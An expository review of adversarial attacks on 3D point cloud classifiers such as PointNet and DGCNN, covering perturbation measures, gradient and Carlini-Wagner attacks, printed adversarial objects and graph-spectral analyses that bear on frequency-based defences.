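# Adversarial robustness of 3D point cloud classifiers and frequency-domain defences

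## Point clouds, the networks that classify them, and their frequencies

A point cloud is an unordered set of points in space, each with x, y and z coordinates. Depth cameras and laser scanners produce point clouds directly, and software can sample them from the surface of a 3D model. Robotics, autonomous driving and medical imaging use neural networks to recognise objects from point clouds. Like image classifiers, these networks are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to the input chosen to cause errors. Attackers usually perturb a point cloud by shifting its points slightly. *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds* (Xiang, Qi and Li, 2018) was one of the earliest studies of such attacks.

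Since 2022 some researchers have analysed the problem in terms of frequency. They write a shape as a sum of patterns, from smooth ones that carry its rough outline to rapidly varying ones that carry its fine detail, and ask which patterns an attack disturbs and whether weakening some of them protects the classifier. Some of this work instead studies common corruptions, which are changes that no attacker chose, such as sensor noise, rotation or missing points. A network that copes with sensor noise may still be fooled by an attack, so robustness to corruptions and robustness to attacks need separate evidence.

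### The two main datasets

Most experiments use ModelNet40, a collection of 12,311 computer-aided design (CAD) models in 40 categories such as airplane, chair and lamp, with 9,843 models for training and 2,468 for testing. The standard preparation comes from *PointNet* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2016), which sampled 1,024 points uniformly from the faces of each model and scaled them to fit inside a sphere of radius 1.

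Unlike CAD models, which are complete and free of noise, scans of real objects have holes, uneven density and bits of the surroundings stuck to them. To test classifiers on such scans, Uy, Pham and colleagues (2019) built the ScanObjectNN dataset, described in *Revisiting Point Cloud Classification*. They took 2,902 objects in 15 categories from 700 scanned indoor scenes and made several variants. The easiest, OBJ_ONLY, contains the objects cut out cleanly. For the hardest, PB_T50_RS, they shifted the box around each object by up to half its size, rotated and rescaled it, and collected whatever points lay inside. They did this five times per object and discarded any result that kept less than half of the object's own points. This variant has 14,298 clouds out of a possible 14,510, which *Let Images Give You More* (2022) lists as 11,416 for training and 2,882 for testing. The literature gives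 two quite different sizes for ScanObjectNN because some papers count the 2,902 objects and others count the clouds in this variant.

Classifiers trained on CAD models perform poorly on scans. On the 11 categories that the two datasets share, with the background removed, PointNet trained on ModelNet40 correctly classified 42.3% of the OBJ_ONLY scans and 31.1% of the hardest ones. DGCNN, a later network, scored 49.3% and 36.8%. When trained on scans, PointNet and DGCNN reached 68.2% and 78.1% on the hardest variant, compared with roughly 89% and 92% when trained and tested on ModelNet40. Uy and colleagues list low-frequency noise, which bends a surface gently instead of roughening it, among the differences between scans and CAD models. Testing a defence only on ModelNet40 therefore does not expose it to this kind of noise. Both datasets remain in standard use, and *Enhancing point cloud analysis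 via neighbor aggregation correction* (2025) uses both to evaluate a new network.

### PointNet and DGCNN

A network that receives a list of points ought to give the same answer whatever the order of the list. Qi and colleagues built this property into PointNet. The network applies one small function h, itself a neural network, to every point separately and turns the three coordinates into 1,024 features. Then, for each feature, it keeps only the largest value that any point attains:

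u = max { h(x₁), h(x₂), …, h(xₙ) }

The maximum does not depend on the order of the points. A few ordinary layers turn the 1,024 numbers in u into a score for each category. Two auxiliary networks predict matrices that align the input and the intermediate features, which raised accuracy on ModelNet40 from 87.1% to 89.2%. The maximum matters more than the alignment. In the version without alignment, replacing the maximum with an average over the points lowered accuracy from 87.1% to 83.8%.

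If one feature measured height, its maximum would be the height of the object's top, and lower points could move without changing that maximum as long as they stayed below the top. Qi and colleagues call the points that supply at least one maximum the critical points. They proved that these points alone determine the output, so deleting any others changes nothing, and that there are never more critical points than features. Adding points also changes nothing if their features stay below the existing maxima. In their tests, removing half of the points lowered accuracy by 2.4 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on the sampling method. These results concern accidental damage, but an attacker who knows the network can find the critical points and move only those.

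Because PointNet treats each point alone until the maximum, no feature can register whether a point lies on a flat panel or on an edge. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamic Graph CNN for Learning on Point Clouds*, brought in the neighbours. Their network, DGCNN, links each point i to its 20 nearest neighbours j and computes for every link

eᵢⱼₘ = ReLU( θₘ · (xⱼ − xᵢ) + φₘ · xᵢ )

Here m indexes the features, θₘ and φₘ are learned weights, and ReLU turns negative values into zero. The difference xⱼ − xᵢ describes the local shape, while xᵢ gives the point's position on the object. The new value of feature m at point i is the largest eᵢⱼₘ among its neighbours. Wang and colleagues named this operation EdgeConv. They stacked four such layers, joined the outputs and then pooled over all the points, much as PointNet does. PointNet is the special case of their network in which each point's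 only neighbour is itself.

DGCNN recomputes each point's neighbours at every layer, using distance between features instead of distance in space. Points on two legs of a table can become neighbours in a deep layer, despite being far apart on the object, because their features are similar. The full network reached 92.9% accuracy on ModelNet40, and recomputing the neighbours accounts for about 0.7 percentage points of that. The number of neighbours has a larger effect, with accuracy of 90.5% for 5 neighbours, 92.9% for 20 and 92.4% for 40. A perturbation that shifts a point can change which points exchange information as well as the point's own features.

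### How large is a perturbation?

The original cloud is P, a table with n rows and three columns, and the displacement is Δ, so the attacked cloud is P + Δ and row δᵢ is the shift of point i. The most common measure of the displacement's size is its l2 norm, ‖Δ‖, which is the square root of the sum of all the squared coordinate changes. If an attacker spreads a total l2 budget of 1.25 evenly over 1,024 points, moving each by a distance d, then ‖Δ‖ = √1024 · d = 32d, so d = 1.25/32, or about 0.039 on an object of radius 1. For comparison, 1,024 points scattered at random over a sphere of that radius lie on average about 0.055 from their nearest neighbour. The attacker can also concentrate the budget on fewer points, moving 100 points by 0.125 each or a single point by 1.25, which is more than the object's radius.

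A limit on the largest shift of any point, max ‖δᵢ‖, rules out such jumps. Many experiments instead cap the shift in each coordinate, which is slightly looser. With a cap of 0.05 per coordinate, a point can still move 0.05 × √3, or about 0.087, along a diagonal. *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks* (2020) uses caps from 0.01 to 0.075 on coordinates between −1 and 1.

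Total l2 budgets vary far more. *Extending Adversarial Attacks and Defenses to Deep 3D Point Cloud Classifiers* (Liu, Yu and Su, 2019) uses a budget of 1 for most of its attacks on the whole cloud, and the tests in *AdvPC* (2019) use 1.8 and 4.0. *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks* sets the budget at δ√(3n), with δ equal to 0.08, 0.16 or 0.32, which gives 4.4, 8.9 and 17.7 for 1,024 points. Two claims of robustness to l2 attacks can therefore refer to budgets that differ by more than a factor of ten.

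Liu and colleagues also tried limiting each point's movement to 0.05. If all 1,024 points had moved that far in a single step, the total would have been 1.6, but the average they measured on PointNet was 1.2, equivalent to about 580 points moving the full distance. This is probably because PointNet takes a maximum over the points, so a point that supplies no maximum doesn't affect the output, and the gradient provides no direction in which to move it.

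These numbers have no physical unit. *Dynamics-aware Adversarial Attack of Adaptive Neural Networks* (2022) makes this caveat about budgets on ModelNet40, where preprocessing scales every object to the same size. A shift of 0.039 is about 4 centimetres on a sofa that reaches a metre from its centre, and about 2 millimetres on a cup that reaches 5 centimetres.

Both norms compare each point in the altered cloud with a known counterpart in the original, so they cannot be used when the attacker adds points. The Chamfer and Hausdorff distances instead use the squared distance from each point in the altered cloud to the nearest point in the original. As Xiang and colleagues define them, the Chamfer distance is the average of these squared distances and the Hausdorff distance is the largest. The table applies all four measures to 1,024 points on a sphere of radius 1.

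| Change | Total l2 | Largest shift | Chamfer | Hausdorff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One point moves 0.3 straight outwards | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00009 | 0.09 |
| Every point moves 0.039 straight outwards | 1.25 | 0.039 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 |
| Two points that lie 1 apart change places | 1.41 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The stray point in the top row barely changes an average over 1,024 points, so the attack in *Geometry-Aware Generation of Adversarial Point Clouds* (2019) uses the Hausdorff distance alongside the Chamfer distance. The bottom row shows a weakness of the norms, since ‖Δ‖ exceeds 1.25 even though the set of points is unchanged, as is the output of any network that ignores their order. Definitions also differ between papers, and Chamfer values from two papers are comparable only if the formulas match. For example, *Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds* (2020) computes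 both distances without squaring, from the altered cloud to the original and back, and keeps the larger result for each.

### The graph Fourier transform

The frequencies of sound and images are defined on a regular grid of samples. A point cloud has no grid, so its frequencies are defined on a graph that links nearby points. *Exploring the Devil in Graph Spectral Domain for 3D Point Cloud Attacks* (Hu, Liu and Hu, 2022) and *Improving Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition from a Fourier Perspective* (Miao, Dong and colleagues, 2024) both compute these frequencies with the graph Fourier transform (GFT).

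The construction begins by linking each point to its k nearest neighbours. Miao and colleagues set k = 30 and give the link between points i and j the weight wᵢⱼ = exp(−dᵢⱼ²), where dᵢⱼ is the distance between them. The weights fill an n × n matrix W, with zeros for unlinked pairs. Hu and colleagues give every link a weight of 1. The two weightings differ little on objects of radius 1. For 1,024 points on a sphere of that radius, the thirtieth neighbour is roughly 0.34 away and still gets a weight of about 0.89 under Miao and colleagues' formula.

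W is not symmetric if point j is among the nearest neighbours of i but i is not among those of j. Miao and colleagues call their graph directed but treat the matrix they derive from it as symmetric, which is correct only if each link has the same weight in both directions. A simple fix is to link two points whenever either is among the other's nearest neighbours.

Next comes the graph Laplacian, L = D − W. D is a diagonal matrix whose i-th entry is the sum of the weights of all the links at point i. The use of L becomes clear when one assigns a number xᵢ to each point and works out

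xᵀLx = Σ wᵢⱼ (xᵢ − xⱼ)², summed over all links.

The result is small if linked points carry similar numbers and large if they differ. A symmetric L has a decomposition L = UΛUᵀ, in which the columns u₁, …, uₙ of U are patterns over the points, each of length 1 and at right angles to all the others, and the diagonal of Λ holds the eigenvalues in rising order from λ₁ = 0. For each pattern uₖᵀLuₖ = λₖ, so the eigenvalue measures how strongly the pattern varies between neighbours, and in that sense it is a frequency. The transform of the cloud is

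P̂ = UᵀP

with one set of n coefficients for each of x, y and z. The inverse, P = UP̂, recovers the coordinates exactly.

Three points in a row are enough to work this through by hand. Give the links between neighbours the weight 1 and leave the two ends unlinked. Then

```
      1  −1   0
L =  −1   2  −1
      0  −1   1
```

has the eigenvalues 0, 1 and 3, with the patterns

u₁ = (1, 1, 1)/√3,  u₂ = (1, 0, −1)/√2,  u₃ = (1, −2, 1)/√6.

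Adding u₁ to the heights of the points raises the whole row, adding u₂ tilts it and adding u₃ bends it. Lifting the middle point by h gives a height displacement of (0, h, 0), whose coefficients are h/√3, 0 and −2h/√6. The squares of these coefficients are h²/3, 0 and 2h²/3, so two thirds of the displacement's energy (the sum of its squares) is in the highest frequency. Lifting an end point instead puts a third of the energy in the lowest frequency, half in the middle one and a sixth in the highest. Lifting all three points equally puts all the energy in the lowest frequency.

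Lifting one point gives each frequency exactly one third of the energy, averaged over the three points. The average split is also even in any other cloud, because the squares in each row and each column of U add up to 1. If an attacker or a faulty sensor moves points independently at random, the energy spreads evenly over the 1,024 frequencies on average. Miao and colleagues count the first 100 frequencies as low and the other 924 as high, so about 90% of the energy in such noise is high-frequency simply because most frequencies are classed as high.

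For one airplane from ModelNet40, with k = 10, Hu and colleagues found almost 90% of the energy in the lowest 32 frequencies and almost 97% in the lowest 256. The lowest 32 alone preserved the airplane's rough outline. Adding those up to 256 restored more of the local form, though the engines were still missing. They also disturbed 32 consecutive coefficients by 0.2 in each of three bands. Changes in the low band deformed the airplane but left its surface smooth, those in the middle band roughened the surface, and those in the high band produced noise and stray points around a still recognisable silhouette. Hu and colleagues chose their band limits from the energy distribution of this one airplane and remark that no division into bands is established, so "high frequencies" may refer to different ranges in different papers.

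All three disturbances had the same l2 length, however different they looked. The patterns in U have length 1 and stand at right angles, so UUᵀ is the identity matrix, and for any displacement Δ

‖UᵀΔ‖² = trace(ΔᵀUUᵀΔ) = trace(ΔᵀΔ) = ‖Δ‖².

In the three-point example, the squares of the coefficients add up to h². So as long as the graph stays fixed, the coefficient changes of length at most 1.25 are the same as the coordinate changes of length at most 1.25, expressed in rotated axes. An attack limited only by that bound cannot reach any additional clouds by working with frequencies. This equality is specific to the l2 norm. A limit on the largest single coefficient, or separate limits for low and high bands, allows a different set of clouds.

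The assumption of a fixed graph matters because U is computed from the points and changes when they move. If the three points are spaced 1 apart and the weights are exp(−d²), both links have weight 0.37 and the patterns are the ones above. Moving the middle point halfway towards one end changes the weights to 0.11 and 0.78. In the new graph, a lift of the middle point puts 53% of its energy in the highest frequency, instead of 67%. If an attacked cloud and a clean one each have their own graph, their coefficients are also hard to compare because a pattern and its negative are equally valid eigenvectors. A coefficient can therefore change sign without any change in shape. Guarantees stated in terms of coefficients depend on which U they refer to.

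### Spherical harmonics

The second representation does not build its patterns from the points. Naderi, Etemadi and colleagues (2022), in *LPF-Defense*, describe a shape by its radius in each direction from its centre. They lay a regular grid of directions over a sphere around the centroid. For each grid direction, with azimuth θ and polar angle φ, they find the cloud point whose own direction is closest and record its distance from the centre as f(θ, φ). Spherical harmonics are a complete set of patterns on the sphere, and the function f is a weighted sum of them:

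f(θ, φ) = Σ cₗₘ Yₗₘ(θ, φ),  with l = 0, 1, 2, … and m from −l to l.

The degree l plays the part of frequency. Degree 0 is a constant, a perfect sphere. Each degree l has 2l + 1 patterns, which grow more detailed as l rises, and degrees 0 to 31 together have 1,024. To find a coefficient one multiplies f by the complex conjugate of the pattern and integrates over the sphere:

cₗₘ = ∫∫ f(θ, φ) Y*ₗₘ(θ, φ) sin φ dφ dθ.

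Naderi and colleagues first change the coefficients, for instance by shrinking those of high degree, as a low-pass filter does. They then compute the new radius in each direction that had a cloud point assigned to it and place a point at that radius.

Unlike the GFT, this method loses information before any coefficients are changed. Several grid directions can share one cloud point, while other points are matched to no direction and are lost. The rebuilt cloud can therefore have fewer points than the original, so Naderi and colleagues repeat some at random to restore the count. The function f can also store only one radius per direction. If a line from the centre passes through a shelf and then through the side of the cabinet behind it, f can record only one of the two surfaces in that direction.

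The patterns Yₗₘ are the same for every object, before and after an attack, so matching coefficients from two clouds describe the same pattern. Unlike GFT coefficients, these coefficients do not measure displacement. If the points on a perfect sphere slide along its surface and the centroid stays fixed, every radius remains 1 and no coefficient changes, even though ‖Δ‖ can be large, limited only by the size of the sphere.

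## Attack experiments on point coordinates

An attacker who perturbs point coordinates looks for a displacement Δ that is small by one of the measures above and makes the network misclassify P + Δ. Almost all the experiments below are white-box, meaning the attacker has the network's weights and can compute gradients through it. An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong category, while a targeted attack must produce a specific wrong category chosen in advance, which is harder.

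### Gradients and PGD

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower a loss J, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct category. The attacker leaves the weights alone and moves the points to raise J. The computation that gives the gradient for the weights also gives a vector gᵢ for each point, which is the direction in which moving that point raises the loss fastest. For small shifts the effects add up:

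J(P + Δ) ≈ J(P) + Σ gᵢ · δᵢ

Let G be the matrix whose rows are the point gradients gᵢ. With a total l2 budget B, the sum Σ gᵢ · δᵢ is largest for Δ = B · G/‖G‖, which moves points with large gradients far and the others very little. If instead no point may move further than d, each point should move the full distance along its own gradient, δᵢ = d · gᵢ/‖gᵢ‖. If the limit applies to each coordinate, every coordinate should move by the full limit in the direction given by the sign of its gradient, so points move along diagonals. Liu and colleagues tried all three variants and found similar success rates once the step was repeated, though the total-budget variant can leave visible stray points.

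One large step works only if the linear approximation holds over the whole displacement. It often fails, as in PointNet, which takes the maximum of each feature over all points. Suppose one feature measures height, the top point is at 0.90 and the next highest is at 0.85. Lowering the top point by 0.20 lowers the feature by only 0.05, because the second point is then the highest. The estimate from the gradient would be 0.20.

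Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

Pₜ₊₁ = Π( Pₜ + α · Gₜ/‖Gₜ‖ )

Here α is the step length and Π is the projection that enforces the budget. If the displacement from the original cloud is longer than B, Π shrinks it to length B. If the budget instead limits each point separately, Π shrinks only the rows of the displacement that are too long.

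### The Carlini-Wagner form

PGD fixes the size of the perturbation and looks for the greatest damage. The other standard method, which Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner developed for images, looks for the smallest perturbation that produces the error. Xiang and colleagues adapted it to point clouds. For a target category t, they minimise

f(P′) + λ · D(P, P′),  with f(P′) = max( 0, maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(P′) − Zₜ(P′) )

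where Zᵢ is the network's score for category i and D is a distance between the clouds. If a bottle scores 8 as a bottle and 5 as a vase, and the target is vase, then f = 3. It reaches 0 when the vase score catches up, and from then on only the distance matters. If λ is too large, the optimiser keeps the shape intact and never reaches the target, and if λ is too small the damage becomes obvious. Xiang and colleagues searched for a good λ in ten steps of halving and kept the smallest perturbation that worked. D can be any distance with a usable gradient, and most of the later attacks below differ from this one mainly in what they put in its place.

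### Early results

Xiang and colleagues attacked PointNet with 25 test objects from each of the ten largest ModelNet40 categories. They tried to make PointNet misclassify each object as each of the nine other categories, giving 2,250 object-target pairs. Shifting points succeeded for every pair. The average l2 length of the displacement was 0.30, or 0.47 for the hardest pair of categories. Spread evenly over 1,024 points, a displacement of 0.30 moves each point by less than 0.01 on an object of radius 1.

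They also added points without moving the originals. When the new points started at critical points and the optimiser then moved them, the attack also succeeded 100% of the time, with 51 added points on average under the Chamfer distance. Adding three small clusters of points succeeded 99.3% of the time, and adding a single cluster succeeded 78.8% of the time.

The shifted clouds rarely fooled any other network. As untargeted attacks, they succeeded 1.9% of the time against DGCNN and 3.9% against PointNet++, a successor to PointNet that applies the same operation within small neighbourhoods, then to groups of neighbourhoods. Even a second PointNet, trained from different starting weights, misclassified only 5.5% of them. Xiang and colleagues suggest that some special property of 3D networks limits transfer. A simpler explanation is that the method looks for the smallest displacement that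 crosses one network's decision boundary, and another network's boundary lies elsewhere.

The experiments by Liu and colleagues fit that reading. They used gradient steps with larger perturbations on a subset of 16 clearly distinct categories. Among the attacks that fooled PointNet, 14.7% of the ten-step attacks (average length 0.6) also fooled PointNet++, compared with 30.6% of the one-step attacks (length 1.0). Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the ten-step attack fitting one network too closely, as happens with images, but the one-step perturbations were also larger.

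On all 40 categories, they attacked only clouds that the network had classified correctly. These were the success rates for untargeted attacks:

| Attack by Liu and colleagues | PointNet | PointNet++ |
|---|---|---|
| One step, total budget of 1 | 58.8% | 36.5% |
| Ten steps, total budget of 1 | 90.1% | 96.4% |
| Same, each shift limited to the average gap between neighbours | 77.0% | 91.2% |
| Same, points kept on the object's surface | 26.0% | 24.5% |
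| Ten steps, limit of 0.05 on each point | 88.1% | 96.6% |
| A few selected points, large jumps | 56.4% | 9.8% |

### Proposed causes and the evidence for them

Alonso, Li and Li (2026) give several reasons in *Beyond Defenses* why such small changes work. One is the linear hypothesis, which they carry over from images. A cloud of 1,024 points has 3,072 coordinates, and shifts too small to notice can add up if they all push the loss in the same direction. In the first-order formula above, a displacement along G raises the loss by B‖G‖. A random displacement of the same length typically changes it by B‖G‖/√3072, about 55 times less, and is as likely to lower the loss as to raise it. This would explain how a network can tolerate sensor noise and still fail under attack.

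Liu and colleagues' results support a loose version of the idea, since attacks limited to 0.05 on each point still succeeded 88% and 97% of the time. They do not support the strictly linear version, in which one long step should do at least as well as ten short ones. On PointNet the single step succeeded less often, although its displacements on the 16-category subset were longer on average (1.0 against 0.6). The small effects do accumulate, but over steps whose direction changes with the gradient.

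PointNet's max pooling may be a more specific cause of its vulnerability, because the output depends only on the critical points that Qi and colleagues identified. The attack in the last row of Liu and colleagues' table picked one point per round for ten rounds and changed each of its coordinates by 0.5, which moved the point 0.87, most of the object's radius. It fooled PointNet in 56.4% of cases and PointNet++ in 9.8%. *Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds* shows a cloud of 1,024 points that PointNet misclassifies after only 15 of them move.

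Experiments have confirmed that a handful of points can determine PointNet's classification. It is less certain that the maximum is the cause, because PointNet++ also takes maxima and resists this attack much better. Liu and colleagues think PointNet++ can ignore large jumps in point positions because it groups nearby points. None of these experiments tests the maximum's role directly by replacing it with an average and repeating the attack. The critical points also do not make PointNet depend on only a few points in every attack. The previous section's estimate that about 580 points were displaced suggests that several hundred points have a nonzero gradient.

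For networks such as DGCNN, Alonso and colleagues point to the neighbour graph, which can change abruptly when points shift slightly. They argue from the network's design, so this remains a conjecture. An experiment could test it by attacking DGCNN once as usual and once with the neighbours fixed from the clean cloud. Ordinary gradients also carry no information about a change of neighbours, since the nearest 20 stay the same until they suddenly switch, so an attack that follows these gradients changes the graph only by accident.

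The graph cannot be the main cause of vulnerability in general. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *APC*, ran 11 attacks on undefended networks, including PointNet, PointNet++ and DGCNN. PointNet, which has no graph, had the lowest or joint lowest accuracy under ten of them.

The last proposed cause is that an attack moves points off the surface, to places where no training point lay. Here there is a direct test. After perturbing a point p, Liu and colleagues projected it back onto the plane of the mesh triangle it came from,

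p′ = p − n[ n · (p − t₁) ]

with n the unit normal of the triangle and t₁ one of its corners. They then moved any point that had left the triangle back to its edge. The success rate of the ten-step attack fell from 90.1% to 26.0% on PointNet and from 96.4% to 24.5% on PointNet++.

Part of that fall comes from the projection shrinking the perturbation, from 0.6 to 0.2 on average in the 16-category subset. Larger budgets raised the success rate only to a plateau of 30% to 40%, so the smaller perturbation does not explain the whole fall. The projection also does more than keep points on the surface. It confines each point to its own triangle, where it can hardly move if the surface is curved and finely meshed. Still, gradient attacks clearly gain a great deal from moving points off the surface.

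Some attacks still succeeded when points could only slide within their triangles. This movement changes only how densely the points cover the surface, so uneven spacing alone can mislead both networks. Alonso and colleagues list sampling density among the cues that networks learn to use even though it carries no information about the shape. They hypothesise more broadly that networks amplify some harmless changes to the surface into large changes in their features. They report that a training method based on this idea raised average accuracy under attack on ModelNet40 by 20 percentage points. The method also gives the network new inputs, such as local curvature, and trains it on rotated and jittered copies, so the gain does not show that the proposed cause is the right one.

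### Constraints in later attacks

Stray points give an attack away to a person and to simple filters, so later work mostly added constraints against them. Tsai, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Adversarial Objects against Deep Learning Models*, kept the Carlini-Wagner form and added a penalty on isolated points. For each point they average the squared distances to its k nearest neighbours in the attacked cloud:

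dᵢ = (1/k) Σ ‖pᵢ − pⱼ‖², summed over the k neighbours j

The penalty applies only where dᵢ exceeds a threshold, so ordinary variation in spacing is not penalised. The method also uses the Chamfer distance, limits each shift to 0.1 and forbids pushing points into the object. Tsai and colleagues also changed f so that the optimiser continues until the target score leads by 15, which leaves a margin against later disturbance. Other papers call this method the kNN attack.

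The attack in *Geometry-Aware Generation of Adversarial Point Clouds* adds a local curvature term to its Chamfer and Hausdorff penalties, so the perturbed surface should curve roughly like the original, even where points have moved.

*Shape-invariant 3D Adversarial Point Clouds* (2022) restricts the direction of each shift instead of penalising the outcome. It moves points along the surface by removing the part of the gradient g that lies along the surface normal n, which leaves g − (n · g)n. The attack ranks points by a sensitivity map. In a test of this ranking on PAConv, another point cloud network, moving points by 0.03 each, from most to least sensitive, lowered accuracy much faster than moving them in other orders.

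This attack complicates the off-surface explanation. In Jung and colleagues' experiments, it reduced all three networks to below 2% accuracy, although it moves points in directions tangent to the surface. On a sphere of radius 1, a tangential step of 0.03 ends less than 0.0005 above the surface, but at the edge of a table top the same step can carry a point off the object. Even so, the points stay close enough to the surface that these networks are unlikely to fail only when points are well clear of it.

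*AdvPC* presents an attack designed to fool networks that the attacker cannot inspect. It uses an autoencoder, a network trained to compress a cloud and rebuild it. The perturbed cloud must fool the accessible network both before and after the autoencoder rebuilds it. Rebuilding presumably removes details that matter only to one network, so the perturbation that survives is more likely to fool others. In exchange, the attack is somewhat less successful on the accessible network. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Point Sets*, found that attacks also transfer better to other networks with momentum, a simpler technique in which each step follows the accumulated sum of past gradients instead of the latest one alone.

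Zhang and colleagues also attacked by removing points. Removing a point affects PointNet only if the point is critical, in which case each feature it determines drops to the second largest value. In the earlier example with heights of 0.90 and 0.85, the drop is 0.05. They multiplied each drop by the gradient of the correct category's score with respect to that feature, and summed the results over all features for which the point was critical. They then deleted the point with the highest total and recomputed the totals before deleting the next.

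Dropping attacks leave the remaining points in place, so neither a limit on how far points can shift nor a filter for stray points applies. Of all these attacks, dropping is the most similar to a common corruption, except that the attacker chooses which points to remove.

Jung and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison of these attacks on ModelNet40. The table shows accuracy under each attack without any defence. They report 87.6% accuracy on clean clouds.

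| Attack | PointNet | PointNet++ | DGCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 11.7% | 48.2% | 30.6% |
| Carlini-Wagner, shifting points | 0.0% | 80.9% | 4.3% |
| kNN | 4.7% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Geometry-aware | 0.0% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| Shape-invariant | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| AdvPC | 0.0% | 13.2% | 0.9% |
| Point dropping | 36.1% | 58.8% | 58.1% |

The attacks limit their perturbations differently, so the rows do not rank them by strength. PointNet++ keeps 80.9% accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack but less than 2% under the kNN and shape-invariant attacks, so the higher figure is not evidence of robustness. It is probably high because the basic Carlini-Wagner attack stops right at the decision boundary, where even a tiny difference in processing can undo it. Point dropping lowers the accuracy of PointNet and DGCNN the least of all the attacks in the table, but the loss is still large for both networks.

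### Printed and rescanned objects

All these results assume that the attacker can input exact coordinates to the network. An attacker who can only place an object in front of a scanner needs a perturbation that survives being made into a solid surface and then scanned at points the attacker does not choose.

Tsai and colleagues examined the stages separately. They attacked PointNet++ with 20 objects from each of six categories, built a closed mesh from each attacked cloud and sampled new points from the mesh in two ways. The first method took the surface points nearest to the attacked ones, which largely preserves the attacker's spacing, and the second sampled at random. The table gives success rates averaged over the six categories, for the network that takes 1,024 points.

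| Goal of the attack | Original attacked points | Mesh, nearest points | Mesh, random points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong category | 99.9% | 95.3% | 50.2% |
| The likeliest wrong category | 97.2% | 92.1% | 46.8% |
| A random wrong category | 71.7% | 60.8% | 6.8% |

The last two columns come from the same meshes, so the drop in untargeted success from 95.3% to 50.2% must come from where the points lie on the surface. Nearly half of the untargeted successes depended on the attacker's choice of point positions, as did almost all of the successes with random targets. Success rates also varied widely between categories. With random points, the untargeted attack still worked on 92.5% of bottles but on only 15.6% of monitors.

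Tsai and colleagues then printed ten attacked objects, scanned them and sampled 50,000 points from each scan. Seven still fooled PointNet++, but with only ten objects, the true success rate could plausibly be between about 35% and 93%. The attack failed mostly on complex objects that lost many points during scanning, and on hollow ones such as cups and bowls, whose insides the scanner could not capture fully. They do not mention printing unmodified copies for comparison. The ScanObjectNN results show that networks trained on CAD models make many mistakes on scans even without an attack, so printing and scanning alone may have caused some of the seven errors.

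Two years before their Fourier study, Miao, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Isometric 3D Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, took the surface as the thing to attack. They move the vertices of a mesh and sample points from it during the optimisation, so the attack cannot come to rely on particular points. To keep the object natural, they penalise changes in Gaussian curvature, which they compute at each vertex v as

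K(v) = ( 2π − Σ θᵢ ) / A(v)

where the θᵢ are the angles of the triangles that meet at v and A(v) is the area around it. On a flat panel the angles add up to 2π and K is 0. At the corner of a cube, three right angles add up to 3π/2, which leaves π/2 to divide by the area.

Miao and colleagues state a theorem that two surfaces with similar curvature are nearly isometric, meaning that lengths along them nearly agree. Similar curvature does not guarantee this, because stretching a flat panel to twice its width doubles lengths in that direction but leaves the curvature K at 0 everywhere. Their definition of nearly isometric includes a constant whose size they do not specify, and the theorem covers the stretched panel only if that constant is so large that the definition rules out almost nothing. The attack can still work as intended without the theorem, because the method has a separate penalty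 on edge lengths.

In their comparison of targeted attacks on resampled meshes, the point-wise methods did badly. The kNN attack succeeded in 14.8% of cases on PointNet, 6.2% on PointNet++ and 4.2% on DGCNN, and the geometry-aware attack in 19.7%, 11.2% and 8.2%. The kNN figure for PointNet++ is close to the 6.8% that Tsai and colleagues themselves reported for random targets. Mesh Attack, an earlier method that also moves vertices, succeeded in 88.1%, 94.8% and 66.8% of cases on the same three classifiers, and the new attack in 98.5%, 99.6% and 84.2%.

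For the printed objects, Miao and colleagues made the attack robust to changes such as rotation. The usual method, expectation over transformation (EOT), averages the loss over random transformations. Their method, MaxOT, instead searches for a varied set of the most harmful transformations and optimises against those. The robust attack distorted the shapes more, raising the Chamfer distance on PointNet from 0.0031 for the basic attack to 0.0074. In simulation, MaxOT succeeded in 82.5% of cases, compared with 76.2% for EOT.

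Miao and colleagues printed 50 objects made with each version of their attack and scanned them. PointNet gave the attacker's chosen category in 80.1% of trials with MaxOT and 72.4% with EOT, only two to four percentage points below the simulated rates. The gap between the versions is about four objects out of 50, too few to show which is better in practice. The overall rate is more convincing than Tsai and colleagues' seven out of ten because the sample is larger and damage from scanning would rarely produce the exact category the attacker wanted. Miao and colleagues say that earlier methods lose their effect when printed, but their table of printed results includes only the two versions of their own attack.

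Adversarial objects can still fool a classifier after being scanned, at least for PointNet and for objects scanned at close range, but the success rates of point-wise attacks are a poor measure of this threat. An attack with a 100% success rate when it edits coordinates directly may lose half or nearly all of its successes when the points come from a scan. The original success rates do apply to an attacker who can alter the data after the scan.

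## Measurements of where perturbations and sensitivity lie in the spectrum

Most frequency-based defences assume that low frequencies carry an object's identity and that adversarial perturbations lie mostly in the high frequencies. If both assumptions hold, a low-pass filter can remove an attack and leave the object recognisable. Published measurements support the first assumption fairly well, but the evidence for the second is much weaker, partly because few of the measurements were made on actual attacks.

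### Clean shapes and the share expected by chance

Liu, Hu and Li (2022), in *Point Cloud Attacks in Graph Spectral Domain*, computed the GFT of several ModelNet40 clouds, linking each of the 1,024 points to its 10 nearest neighbours. The lowest 100 frequencies held almost 75% of the energy and the lowest 400 almost 90%. Hu and colleagues, an overlapping team, had earlier found almost 90% in the lowest 32 frequencies of their airplane, also with 10 neighbours. Liu, Hu and Li do not explain the difference, but in both results a small fraction of the frequencies holds most of the shape's energy.

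They used these figures to divide the spectrum into a low band (the first 100 frequencies), a middle band (the next 300) and a high band (the last 624). An airplane rebuilt from the middle or high band alone had no usable shape. Adding noise to each band in turn had much the same effects as in Hu and colleagues' experiment.

In discussing defences, Liu, Hu and Li cite this analysis as evidence that perturbations concentrate in the middle and high bands. However, the analysis only covers noise that they added to each band themselves, so it shows what a high-frequency perturbation looks like but not whether attacks produce one.

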